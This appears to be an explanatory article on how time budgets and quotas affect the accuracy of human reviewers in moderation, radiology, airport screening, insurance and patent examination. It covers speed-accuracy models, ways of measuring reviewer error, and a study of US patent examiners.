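# Time pressure and decision quality among human reviewers of high-volume queues

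## What happens when more items arrive than reviewers have time to examine?

Many institutions rely on people to decide long queues of separate items. Patent examiners grant or refuse applications, benefit and immigration judges allow or deny claims, radiologists mark scans as normal or suspicious, and content moderators leave posts up or take them down. They usually work under a time limit or a target, and researchers in several fields have asked how that affects what they approve and refuse, and how often they are wrong.

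The question now also arises for people who supervise AI agents, software that carries out tasks on its own and stops at intervals to ask for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out large empirical gaps in the research on this kind of supervision, so it makes sense to look at the older occupations first.

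The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) describes Álvaro, a TikTok moderator in Bogotá who worked from 6am to 3pm with two hours of breaks. His target was 900 videos a day, with about 15 seconds to view each one. Moderators who missed their targets could lose a monthly bonus worth up to a quarter of their salary. At that rate, his seven working hours allowed 28 seconds per video, which left about 13 seconds after viewing for everything else the job involved.

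Álvaro's videos form a review queue, a stream of items waiting for a person to approve, refuse or classify them. His 15 seconds are a time budget, the time an employer allows or expects a reviewer to spend on one item. The 900 videos are a quota, the number of items (or, in some offices, work credits) a reviewer must complete in a set period. A quota implies a time budget even if the employer doesn't state one, because dividing the hours by the items gives the average time available for each.

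The approval rate is the share of decided items that a reviewer approves, whether approval means granting a patent, allowing a claim, clearing a scan or leaving a video up. Most queues have a default outcome, which is the decision an item gets if the reviewer finds no reason to decide otherwise. A false approval is an approved item that a full review under the same standard would have refused, and a false refusal is the reverse. A reviewer who correctly applies a harsh rule therefore makes no errors in this sense, even if the results are unwelcome.

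An approval rate alone doesn't show how many claims a reviewer wrongly approved or wrongly refused. Suppose 90 of 100 claims deserve approval. A reviewer who approves exactly those 90 has an approval rate of 90%. A colleague who refuses ten good claims and approves all ten bad ones has the same rate, but has decided 20 of the 100 claims wrongly.

### The arithmetic of capacity

A reviewer with 480 working minutes who needs five minutes for a proper look at each item can decide 96 items in a day. If 400 arrive and she must decide them all, each gets 72 seconds. More generally, if N items arrive, reviewers examine a share f of them for t minutes each, and R reviewers work H minutes a day, then

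f × N × t ≤ R × H

When N rises, something else in the inequality has to move, or else the surplus waits.

If the unreviewed items wait, the queue grows by 304 items a day. After five days, 1,520 items are outstanding, which is almost 16 days of work for this reviewer. She will never catch up unless arrivals drop below 96 a day.

Reviewers can keep the queue from growing by spending less time on each item. *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 content moderators in India. *Judgement call* (University of Queensland, 2025), a summary of that research, puts their load at around 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds per item. At that load, a shift with no breaks allows an average of 19.2 seconds per item.

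Some items can also go without review. In the worked example, the reviewer examines 96 items properly, and the other 304, just over three quarters of the total, get the default outcome or none at all. Those 304 may not be a random selection. Chatterjee watched moderators over shared screens and saw them take the items they could assess quickly and leave the complex ones outstanding.

The remaining option is to add reviewers. Four hundred items at five minutes each take 2,000 minutes, a little over four reviewers' days, so an employer with one reviewer needs five. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) cites figures from Gillespie showing that Facebook's paid moderators grew from 150 in 2009 to as many as 15,000 in 2021. Organisations often mix these responses. For example, two reviewers who must clear 400 items between them have 144 seconds for each, double the 72 seconds one reviewer would have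 but less than half the five minutes a proper review takes.

### Why faster decisions are worse decisions

A reviewer cannot hire colleagues or stop the intake, but she can change how long she spends on each item. Psychologists have studied how such changes affect accuracy for more than a century, calling the effect the speed-accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first demonstration of the trade-off in choices to 1911, when Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length, asked which was longer, and found an orderly relation between the time they took and how often they were right.

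The explanation that most researchers now favour grew out of a problem similar to reviewing, which Heitz illustrates with an inspector deciding whether a batch of goods contains too many defects. She tests one unit after another, and each result changes the odds that the batch is bad. Because every test takes time, she should stop once the odds reach a level she set in advance. Abraham Wald formalised this as the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps errors near a chosen rate with as few tests as possible. People behave somewhat like the inspector. In a 1958 experiment, Becker let participants look at as many lettered cards as they needed before naming the distribution the cards came from, and their choices roughly matched Wald's predictions.

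Later models carry the idea over to quick judgements. In the drift-diffusion model, which *Knowing When to Move* (2026) sets out in a review of behaviour in traffic, a running tally of evidence D changes from moment to moment:

dD = v dt + σ dW

Here v is the average pull of the evidence, which is stronger in clearer cases, and σ dW is random noise. The person decides when the tally reaches an upper or a lower threshold, one for each answer. When the thresholds are far apart, the noise has time to average out, so decisions are slow and mostly right. Time pressure brings the thresholds closer to the starting point, so the person decides on less evidence and noise more often carries the tally to the wrong threshold.

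People can make many more errors when they decide only slightly faster. In an experiment in *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset*, people judged moving patterns. When told to be accurate, they took 593 milliseconds on average and got 98% right. Instructions to be fast cut their average time by 16%, to 498 milliseconds, but raised their error rate fivefold, from 2% to 10%.

Incentives, like instructions, can move the threshold. Heitz describes an experiment in which Fitts rewarded people with points. In the speed condition, participants lost half a point for a correct answer that came too slowly but only a tenth of a point for a fast wrong answer. Fitts swapped the two penalties in the accuracy condition. Participants became faster and sloppier in the speed condition, and slower and more careful in the accuracy condition, without anyone telling them to. A bonus for volume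 creates the same incentive as the speed condition when reviewers lose more by missing a target than by making a mistake.

Another way reviewers could save time is to examine some items properly and guess at the rest. Ollman proposed this "fast guess" account, and Yellott's results on a very easy colour task fitted it. But when Swensson used a harder task and set aside the likely guesses, accuracy still varied with speed. Reed found the same after making early guesses impossible. People under pressure do guess at some items, but they also seem to examine the others less fully.

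Time pressure probably changes how a reviewer examines an item as well as when she stops, though the effect on stopping seems to be larger. In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) had 20 people each make 5,000 judgements about the tilt of a briefly shown pattern, at five levels of speed pressure. A model in which pressure changed only the threshold, the amount of evidence needed to decide, could not reproduce the pattern of response times. When the researchers let every part of the model vary, all of them changed with speed pressure. *The samplr package*, which relies on work by Ratcliff and McKoon, still describes the change in threshold as the largest effect, ahead of changes in the time spent outside the decision itself and in the rate at which evidence comes in.

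### Where a time cut hurts

The curve of accuracy against time has a typical shape. The psychologist Wickelgren, whose argument *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* retells, described three parts: an initial delay in which people do no better than chance, a steep rise, and a ceiling beyond which more time brings no improvement. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* gives his equation:

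d′(t) = λ[1 − e^(−β(t − δ))] for t > δ, and 0 before that

The measure d′ expresses how well a person tells two kinds of item apart. It starts to rise at time δ, when looking begins to help, then improves at speed β up to a ceiling of λ. Psychologists prefer d′ to the percentage of correct decisions because that percentage can be misleading. If 95 of 100 claims deserve approval, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 95% of the time, but her d′ is zero because she cannot tell good claims from bad ones.

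For a worked example a percentage is easier to follow. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* uses this form, with τ here standing for the parameter that sets how slowly accuracy climbs:

P(t) = c + (1 − c)[1 − e^(−(t − δ)/τ)]

P is the share of correct answers and c is the chance level, which is 0.5 for a choice between two options. An imaginary claims reviewer sees equal numbers of good and bad claims, starts to beat chance after 20 seconds, and has a τ of 60 seconds. Both times are invented for the arithmetic.

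| Time per item | Items decided in 480 minutes | Share correct | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96 | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| 4 minutes | 120 | 98.7% | 1.5 |
| 2 minutes | 240 | 90.6% | 23 |
| 72 seconds | 400 | 79.0% | 84 |
| 1 minute | 480 | 74.3% | 123 |

Cutting a review from five minutes to four lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, while cutting it from two minutes to one lowers it by 16. In the second minute, the reviewer is still finding much of the evidence that could change her mind, but by the fifth she has found nearly all of it. But shorter reviews increase the number of correct decisions, from about 96 a day at five minutes each to 316 at 72 seconds, so a manager who counts only output will see an improvement. Whether it is one depends on how much harm an error does and what would have happened to the 304 claims left unreviewed at the slower pace.

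Where a real reviewer sits on her speed-accuracy curve has to be measured, and laboratory studies give only hints. Rafiei and Rahnev found a roughly straight line across the range they tested, though they expected it to flatten if people took longer still. Radiology studies have tested the early part of the curve. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated each image on two occasions, each time after a half-second view. Their two ratings agreed only moderately, with a median weighted kappa of 0.478, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, also found that radiologists beat chance after half a second, but unlimited viewing made no consistent difference to their performance. Some of those images came from women who developed cancer only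 later and contained no abnormality that a reader could point to, so extra time on them could add little.

Reading is closer to most review work than judging the tilt of a pattern is. In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected data on how people read English texts under increasing time pressure. With less time, people read faster, skipped more words and looked back less often, and they understood and remembered less afterwards. Participants did not have to approve or refuse anything, but a reviewer who reads this way could miss the sentence that should have decided the case.

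### Four pressures that are easy to confuse

"Time pressure" can refer to a short time budget, a deadline, a long queue or accumulated fatigue. These often occur together, but each can occur alone, and relieving one may not relieve another.

A short time budget limits the attention a reviewer can give to every item, even when nothing else is waiting. The "response deadlines" of laboratory psychology are time budgets in this sense, despite their name, because they limit one judgement at a time. Whether a budget is short also depends on the item. Seventy-two seconds may be ample for a duplicate invoice but far too little for a long medical file. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats a point from Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello that a time limit does not necessarily create pressure, and describes measures that compare the time available with the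 time required.

A deadline limits when work must be finished, so a reviewer may spend an hour on one case as long as she completes it by Friday. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Metrics for Content Moderation* distinguishes review time, which is how long a moderator takes over a piece of content, from a service target, which may set the longest acceptable time for a whole process. Pressure from a deadline can build as the date approaches. Some modellers represent this with a threshold that falls as time runs out, although *Knowing When to Move* cautions that such a threshold represents the urgency a person may feel and does not measure the pressure itself.

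Having many items waiting or assigned can make a reviewer hurry even where no rule limits their time. Heitz reviews experiments that offer a rough parallel, in which researchers shortened the pause between one answer and the next item but set no limit on the answer itself. Many participants began to decide faster and less accurately. This makes sense for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible per hour, because when the next item is ready at once, each extra second on the current one uses time that could have gone to another. The adjustment can take about 20 trials, and some people never make it. The parallel is limited to the pace of work, because participants had no backlog of angry applicants to worry about.

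Decision fatigue is the claimed decline in the care or quality of a person's decisions after they have made many. A break should relieve it, but the queue grows during the break and less time remains before the deadline.

By two in the afternoon, Álvaro would have felt all of these pressures at once, with 15 seconds for the video on his screen, an hour left to reach 900, more videos waiting and most of a shift behind him. If his accuracy fell at that hour, a researcher could not tell from the drop alone which pressure caused it. To find out, the researcher would need a case in which only one pressure changes, such as an employer cutting the time allowed per video while leaving the hours, deadline and backlog unchanged.

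## How can anyone tell that a reviewer decided wrongly?

A researcher couldn't tell whether Álvaro's accuracy fell in his last hour without knowing which of his decisions were wrong. TikTok could count the videos he left up and time each decision, but neither figure shows what a careful reviewer with unlimited time would have decided.

Researchers and managers can estimate errors in five main ways. They can ask a second person to decide a sample of items again, count the decisions that an appeal body overturns, measure how often reviewers agree, plant test items with known answers, or compare decisions with later events or with the verdict of someone who had more time. All five methods miss some errors, and some also count sound decisions as wrong.

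### Deciding a sample again

An audit sample is a set of decided items, ideally drawn at random, that a second reviewer decides again. Some asylum authorities use such samples in their quality checks. A random sample can include both approvals and refusals, whether or not anyone complained about them.

Small samples easily miss uncommon errors. If 2% of approvals are wrong, the chance that 100 sampled approvals contain no error is

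0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If 1,000 of an office's 50,000 approvals are wrong, an audit of 100 randomly chosen approvals has a 13% chance of finding no errors. An auditor would need to check 149 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Detecting a change in reviewers' error rate can take thousands of audits. Suppose giving reviewers less time raises their error rate from 2% to 3%. A researcher needs to audit about 3,800 decisions from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a conventional significance test. At five minutes each, the audits would take one person about 79 eight-hour days.

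Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 approvals are wrong, and an auditor misjudges 5% of the wrong approvals and 5% of the correct ones. She catches 19 of the 20 wrong approvals but also marks 49 of the 980 correct ones as wrong, so she reports an error rate of 6.8%, more than three times the true rate of 2%.

An auditor who can see the original decision may wrongly go along with it. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a similar problem with case conferences, where one person usually prepares the case and the others converge on that person's view. He recommends that everyone judge the material independently before comparing answers.

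### Counting reversals on appeal

Appeals provide a second decision on some cases without a separate audit. The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that are overturned, can differ greatly from the share of all decisions that are wrong.

Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of the claimants appeal, and a tribunal overturns 80 of the refusals. The reversal rate is 80% of appeals but only 8% of all refusals. Nobody has reviewed the other 900, so even if the tribunal was right every time, the true error rate among refusals could be anywhere from 8%, if all 900 were correct, to 98%, if all were wrong.

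Claimants with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so 80% is probably too high an estimate of the error rate for all refusals. But some people with good claims lack the money, time or advice to appeal, so 8% is probably too low. The same problem applies to appeals of insurance denials.

The reversal rate, which is the share of appeals that succeed, can change even when reviewers make the same decisions. If an office makes 1,000 decisions and 100 people appeal, 80 of them might win. If appealing were easier, another 100 people with weaker cases might appeal and 40 of them might win. The reversal rate would then be 60% instead of 80%, while the proven error rate, which is the share of all decisions reversed, would be 12% instead of 8%. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the reviewer wrongly refused a case, because a tribunal may see new evidence or apply a different standard.

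Appeals are least useful for finding false approvals, since people who got what they asked for rarely appeal. If the same office also approved 9,000 claims, 450 of them wrongly, the tribunal might never see any of the 450. An approval may be challenged if it hurts somebody who notices, such as a company whose rival obtains a patent. But because false approvals are rarely appealed, a manager who judges reviewers by their reversals gives them a reason to approve doubtful claims.

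### Measuring agreement

If two reviewers apply the same standard to the same item and reach opposite decisions, one of them must be wrong. Disagreement can therefore reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which the reviewers agree, but this can be high just because most items get the same decision.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

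κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same approval rate but decided without regard to the other's decisions. Suppose two raters each approve 95% of 1,000 items and agree on 92% of them:

| | Second rater approves | Second rater refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater approves** | 910 | 40 |
| **First rater refuses** | 40 | 10 |

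The two raters would both approve 0.95 × 0.95 of the items by chance and both refuse 0.05 × 0.05, so pₑ = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16, which is not far above chance. At least one rater refused 90 of the items, but both refused only ten of them, so 92% agreement is a poor guide for a manager who cares about refusals.

Kappa's weakness is that it depends heavily on the mix of decisions. Two raters who each approve half the items and agree on 92% have a kappa of 0.84, but with the same agreement it would be lower if they each approved most items. A researcher therefore can't conclude from a lower kappa in one queue that its reviewers are less careful than those in another, unless the approval rates are similar.

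*Can clinicians identify community-acquired pneumonia on ultralow-dose CT?* gives a less extreme example. Ten clinicians each assessed 128 cases after a training course. On average, their assessments matched a radiologist's 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54. Individual clinicians recognised between 62% and 94% of the pneumonia cases and correctly cleared between 30% and 89% of the cases without pneumonia.

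Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Two people who approve everything unread agree completely (kappa is then undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero). Two conscientious reviewers may also agree because both skipped the same page of a file to stay within their time limit. Time pressure could therefore lower accuracy without lowering agreement.

### The insurance noise audit

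Kahneman and his co-authors use "noise" for unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. A noise audit has many people judge the same problem separately and measures how much their answers differ. The best-known example began when Kahneman was consulting for a large insurance company.

An insurance company wrote routine, realistic cases for its underwriters, the specialists who set premiums. In a passage that Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes, Kahneman explains that the cases concerned insuring financial firms against fraud, and that about 50 people read a case and put a dollar value on it. He then picked two underwriters at random and expressed the difference between their premiums as a percentage of the average premium. If one asked for $7,250 and the other for $12,750, they would differ by 55%.

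Underwriters at an insurance company differed by a median of 55% on identical cases, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by a median of 43% on identical claims. The company's executives had expected underwriters to differ by about 10%, Kahneman recalls in Contagious' *Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on the blind spots of judgement*. Kahneman and his co-authors also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, and the median answer was again 10%.

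These figures come from the people who ran the audit, and they describe constructed cases at one company. But the disagreement is not unique to that company. Sibony reports that when an investment firm gave its analysts identical financial data about a business, any two valuations differed by 44% on average. The results are good evidence that experienced professionals can disagree far more than their managers suspect. They provide little evidence about haste, because they compare different people's judgments rather than judgments made under different time limits.

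A noise audit also cannot show which premium was right. Statisticians split the average squared error of a set of judgments into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of errors around that average. If every underwriter set the premium 30% too low, the audit would find no noise and the company would still lose money.

Noise has several sources. Some reviewers are harsher overall than others (level noise). Reviewers may also react differently to particular kinds of case (pattern noise), and one person may decide the same case differently on different days (occasion noise). Fatigue or a bad afternoon would add to this last kind. To measure occasion noise, a researcher must show the same item to the same person twice, as in the study where radiologists rated mammograms after half-second views.

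### Planting items with known answers

A seeded item is a test item with a known right answer, placed in the queue without the reviewer's knowledge. Airport security has used this method on a large scale. The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2016) describes Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional guns or explosives to X-ray images of real passengers' bags. Managers check every month what percentage of these each screener spots, and send anyone below a target for retraining.

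Seeded images let airports test screeners regularly, whereas real bombs are so rare that an airport could wait years to learn whether a screener would notice one. But a screener's score depends on which images the system uses. US officials replaced images that nearly everyone spotted and reconsidered those that people often missed, so a score could change because the test had become harder or easier. The records were also incomplete, with nearly 14% of airports reporting no results in the 2013 fiscal year. Officials said they had switched the system off on some new machines because of software problems.

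Screeners may also recognise a seeded image as a fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 such images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the threat had been added to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had been added to a bag.

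Screeners at that airport had spotted 88% of seeded threats, but the unrealistic images may have inflated that figure. The study doesn't show by how much, because its participants had an hour's introduction to the flaws and unlimited time, whereas a screener at work may not notice the flaws.

Reviewers can also find out about tests that use real objects. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran about 6,500 covert tests a year in which people carried prohibited items through checkpoints. When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the tests run by local staff. Officials suspected that screeners had known about some of the local tests, and staff at seven of the ten airports contacted by the Government Accountability Office said they had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

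Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, adds tests with known answers to the queues in which volunteers review posts. Meta Stack Exchange's *What is the purpose of this test?* explains that the software picks posts already known to be very bad, such as deleted spam, and posts known to be good, such as those with many upvotes and no downvotes. For suggested edits, it inserts random words that look plausible at a glance but make no sense. Reviewers who fail a test get a warning, and those who fail repeatedly can lose their reviewing privileges for days or longer.

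Stack Overflow puts both good and bad test posts in its review queues, so it can catch reviewers who reject everything as well as those who approve everything. The airport system tests only whether screeners miss threats, so a screener who stopped every bag would get a perfect score. Stack Overflow's expected answers are sometimes wrong, because a poor post can collect upvotes. Reviewers can also identify many tests by opening the original post. The site tolerates this because the tests are mainly meant to catch "robo-reviewers" who don't look at posts. Passing therefore shows that a reviewer was paying attention, but it is much weaker evidence of her judgment in difficult cases.

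Seeding can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested 102 students in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of displays contained a T. Extra displays with a known answer, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. The students also took about 8% longer before reporting that there was no T.

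When students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the seeded displays. If the same happens in baggage screening, a screener who sees many seeded guns will get better at finding guns but not necessarily other threats, and her score will overstate how well she finds those other threats. Letter search by students is very different from airport screening, so this risk is plausible but unmeasured.

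### Waiting for the outcome, or asking someone with more time

Sometimes later events reveal a mistake. For example, a radiologist clears a scan and the patient returns with advanced disease, or an insurer pays a claim and then discovers it was fraudulent. Such outcomes don't depend on another reviewer's opinion, so they can expose errors that every reviewer would have made.

A bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was wrong on the information available. Some of the mammograms shown for half a second had no visible abnormality, although the women later developed cancer. Even a full review would have cleared those scans, so clearing them was not a false approval.

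Outcomes are also often visible for only one kind of decision. An insurer that declines to cover a firm doesn't learn whether the firm would have cost it money. A radiologist's missed case may never be discovered if the patient recovers without treatment or goes to another hospital. Researchers are therefore likely to count fewer missed cases than there really are.

A second decision-maker with more time, information or expertise can give an answer sooner. The radiologist in the pneumonia study had this role, and patent researchers compare American decisions with those of the European and Japanese patent offices on the same inventions. The comparison is reliable only if the second decision is right by the same standard. If the radiologist misread a scan, the study counted a clinician who read it correctly as mistaken. Patent offices in different countries apply different laws, so their decisions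 can differ without either being wrong.

### Lenient reviewers and inaccurate reviewers

Approval rates are more informative when an office assigns items at random. If one judge allows 70% of claims and another allows 60%, the first may have received better claims. Random assignment makes their caseloads alike on average, so a large enough gap must come from the judges. If each judge decided 400 claims, a ten-point gap is about three times its standard error and unlikely to be chance. If each decided only 40, the same gap is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance.

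Many offices assign cases by rota or give each new one to whoever is free. Researchers call this quasi-random assignment, and it can be nearly as good as a lottery. The comparison fails when reviewers choose their own items, as the Indian moderators did.

A gap in approval rates shows that one reviewer is more lenient, but it doesn't show who makes more errors. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 claims deserve approval. One reviewer approves all 600 and another 100 that she should have refused. Her colleague approves 500 of the good claims and 100 bad ones, so he wrongly refuses 100 good claims. The more lenient reviewer makes 100 errors and the stricter one makes 200.

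Economists have usually attributed such gaps to preferences, meaning how much a person minds one kind of error compared with the other. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) argue that reviewers may also differ in skill, and they study radiologists using a framework that allows for both. They show that quasi-random assignment can partially identify preferences and skill, narrowing down how much each contributes without always giving an exact answer.

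An invented example shows how this is possible. Three radiologists each receive 1,000 randomly assigned scans, of which 100 show pneumonia:

| Radiologist | Scans flagged | Cases missed | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 120 | 20 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Baker | 180 | 10 | 90 | 2.6 |
| Clark | 180 | 30 | 110 | 1.7 |

Baker flags more scans than Adams, misses fewer cases and raises more false alarms. Her d′, which measures how well she tells scans with pneumonia from scans without it, is almost the same as Adams's, so she could be just as skilled and more worried about missing pneumonia. Clark flags as many scans as Baker, but he misses more cases than Adams and raises more false alarms, so he is worse at telling the scans apart. Extra caution can't explain his additional misses, because a more cautious radiologist with Adams's skill would miss fewer cases.

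If an employer gives a reviewer less time and she starts approving more items, she may have become more lenient, or she may be approving by default because she can no longer tell good items from bad ones. A researcher who has only her approval rate cannot know which explanation is right.

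## Do patent examiners grant more patents when they have less time?

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office get fewer hours per application each time they are promoted to a higher pay grade, so the same person decides the same kind of application under several time budgets over a career. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions and found that they granted more patents after each one. This is some of the best evidence on time budgets from a real review queue, although promotions change other things besides time.

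### How the Patent Office turns a quota into hours

The Patent Office gives an examiner credits for finishing pieces of work and compares those credits with the hours she had available. She can spend a whole week on one application, but she has to take the extra time from another.

The calculation starts with the "expectancy", the time that the office allows for an application in a given technology. USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) puts it at about 19 hours for the quickest fields and about 35 for the slowest. These figures apply to an examiner at grade 12 of the federal pay scale. For everyone else, the office divides by a position factor that rises with grade:

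hours per application = expectancy / position factor

An examiner's time per application is the expectancy divided by a factor that rises with grade, from 0.7 at grade 7 to 1.35 at grade 14. With an expectancy of 25 hours, an examiner gets about 36 hours per application at grade 7, 25 at grade 12 and 18.5 at grade 14.

In fiscal year 2025, examiners spent about 77% of each 80-hour fortnight, or about 62 hours, on examination. The rest went to leave, training and other activities. In 62 hours, an examiner is expected to complete 1.7 of these applications at grade 7 and 3.3 at grade 14. The office reports examiners' output as a percentage of their target. In its example, an examiner who earned 72.7 hours of credit in 69 hours of examination reached 105% of her target.

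Examiners earn two credits, called counts, for each application. According to Wilson-deGrazia (2019), in *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics*, they earn 1.25 counts for a first rejection and 0.75 for the allowance or final rejection that follows. An examiner who allows the application at the first decision earns both counts at once. At grade 14 in the 25-hour technology, an examiner gets 18.5 hours of credit for an immediate allowance and 11.6 for a first rejection, with the rest to come after another round of work.

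Frakes and Wasserman put the average time an examiner has for an application at 19 hours, spread over several years. In that time, she reads the application, searches for "prior art" (earlier patents and publications that bear on whether the invention is new), compares what she finds with the applicant's claims, writes up her decision and answers the applicant's arguments. She often interviews the applicant's lawyer too.

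The law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't state a proper reason for rejecting it must grant the patent, even if they ran out of time to find one. A grant is therefore the default outcome, in the sense used earlier. It is also quicker to write up, because a notice of allowance needs almost no justification. For these reasons, Frakes and Wasserman predicted that examiners with less time would grant more patents, not just make more mistakes in both directions.

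### What happened after each promotion

The researchers collected applications filed from March 2001 that had reached a final outcome by July 2012. They obtained staff lists through freedom of information requests and used them to match each application to its examiner's grade at the time. Examiners granted 68% of the 1,158,689 applications in the main analysis.

Comparing grade 14 examiners with grade 7 examiners would be misleading, since people who stay and rise may have been more generous from the start. The study compares each examiner with herself at other grades. In simplified form, the model is

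G = μᵢ + λₜ + β_g + ε

G is 1 if the examiner grants the application and 0 if she doesn't. The term μᵢ captures how generous examiner i is throughout her career, λₜ captures whatever affected the whole office in year t, and ε is everything else. The coefficient of interest is β_g, the change in the probability of a grant at grade g compared with grade 7.

| Grade | Hours at a 25-hour expectancy | Grant rate compared with grade 7 | Same, with experience controlled |
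|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35.7 | – | – |
| 9 | 31.3 | +3.8 points | +2.6 points |
| 11 | 27.8 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| 12 | 25.0 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| 13 | 21.7 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| 13, with partial signing authority | 20.0 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| 14 | 18.5 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

The last column matters because examiners gain experience as they rise, and experience might change how often they grant. Controlling for experience is difficult because someone who joined in 1997 and has served five years must be working in 2002, so a model that includes exact start year, exact experience and calendar year can't separate their effects. Frakes and Wasserman therefore grouped experience into two-year bands, which assumes that examiners within a band behave alike. The estimated effect of reaching grade 14 then fell from 18.6 percentage points to 10.3.

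Grant rates followed a different pattern with experience, rising by almost 8 points in an examiner's first few years, levelling off, and drifting back to their starting level by year 14. Long service alone therefore doesn't seem to make examiners more generous.

The same pattern appears within each grade. When examiners entered grade 14, their grant rate was 8 percentage points higher than in their first years at grade 12. It then fell by more than 5 points among those who stayed at grade 14 for nine years or more. Frakes and Wasserman think examiners gradually learn to build sound rejections in the hours they have, until the next promotion cuts those hours. Higher pay probably doesn't explain the jumps, because examiners also get substantial raises within a grade, and grant rates don't keep rising with those raises.

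The researchers estimated that if every examiner had the hours given to grade 7, the office's grant rate would fall by about 14 points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. That estimate uses the larger set of figures. Repeating the calculation with the figures that control for experience gives a fall of about 7 points, or roughly 21,000 patents a year out of 300,000 decisions, which is probably the safer estimate to quote.

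### Did examiners search less and grant worse patents?

A higher grant rate could mean that senior examiners recognise good inventions more readily. If lack of time is the cause, we would expect them to cut back on the slowest parts of the job too.

Showing that an invention is obvious is one of an examiner's slowest tasks. To reject a claim for lack of novelty, an examiner needs a single earlier document that covers it. To reject it as obvious, she starts with a document that covers part of the invention, looks for others that supply the missing pieces, and explains why a skilled person would have combined them. Examiners raised an obviousness rejection in 72% of applications.

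Frakes and Wasserman found that obviousness made up an average of 45% of the types of rejection an application received. This share was 4.6 points lower at grade 14 than at grade 7, after allowing for experience. They also found that examiners supplied an average of 55% of the prior art listed in each issued patent, and that this share was 2 points lower at grade 14.

Both drops are consistent with examiners being hurried, but they are small, the measures are crude, and other explanations remain possible. One ground's share of rejections can fall because examiners reject more often on other grounds. The examiner's share of prior art can fall because applicants list more documents, even if the examiner searches just as hard. The rejection data also don't show whether an obviousness rejection covered one claim or all of them, or whether the applicant easily overcame it.

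The researchers judged the quality of the extra patents using 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices. Those offices spend more on each application and, in the researchers' view, apply similar standards. Of these inventions, 44% had succeeded at both offices. Patents that examiners granted at grade 14 were 7 percentage points less likely to have succeeded at both offices than patents they granted at grade 7. The gap was 6.3 points for the European office alone and 4.8 points for the Japanese office alone.

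A small drop in the share of patents that foreign offices also allow can hide a much lower share among the added patents. Suppose an examiner at grade 7 grants 60 of 100 applications, and both foreign offices allow 30 of those 60, or 50%. At grade 14 she grants 70 of 100 similar applications, and both offices allow about 30 of those 70, or 43%. Almost none of the ten extra patents passed abroad. These numbers are invented. The study doesn't report how much grant rates rose among inventions that went to all three offices, so nobody can do this calculation with the real figures.

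Even so, weaker patents aren't necessarily invalid. An examiner who became more lenient for good reasons would also start by granting borderline applications, and those would also fare worse at foreign patent offices than her average patent. Counting the mistaken approvals among the extra patents would require auditing a sample under US law. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually reach the right answer. If so, most of the extra grants are mistakes, but the foreign decisions can't confirm this. The researchers claim only that the extra patents are more questionable than typical ones.

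### Was it really the shortage of time?

Promotions near the top also reduce how much of an examiner's work is reviewed. Up to grade 13, a senior colleague must review her decisions. At grade 13 she can earn partial signing authority, which lets her issue first decisions alone, and at grade 14 she can sign everything. An examiner may take less care when she knows nobody will review her decisions, regardless of how much time she has.

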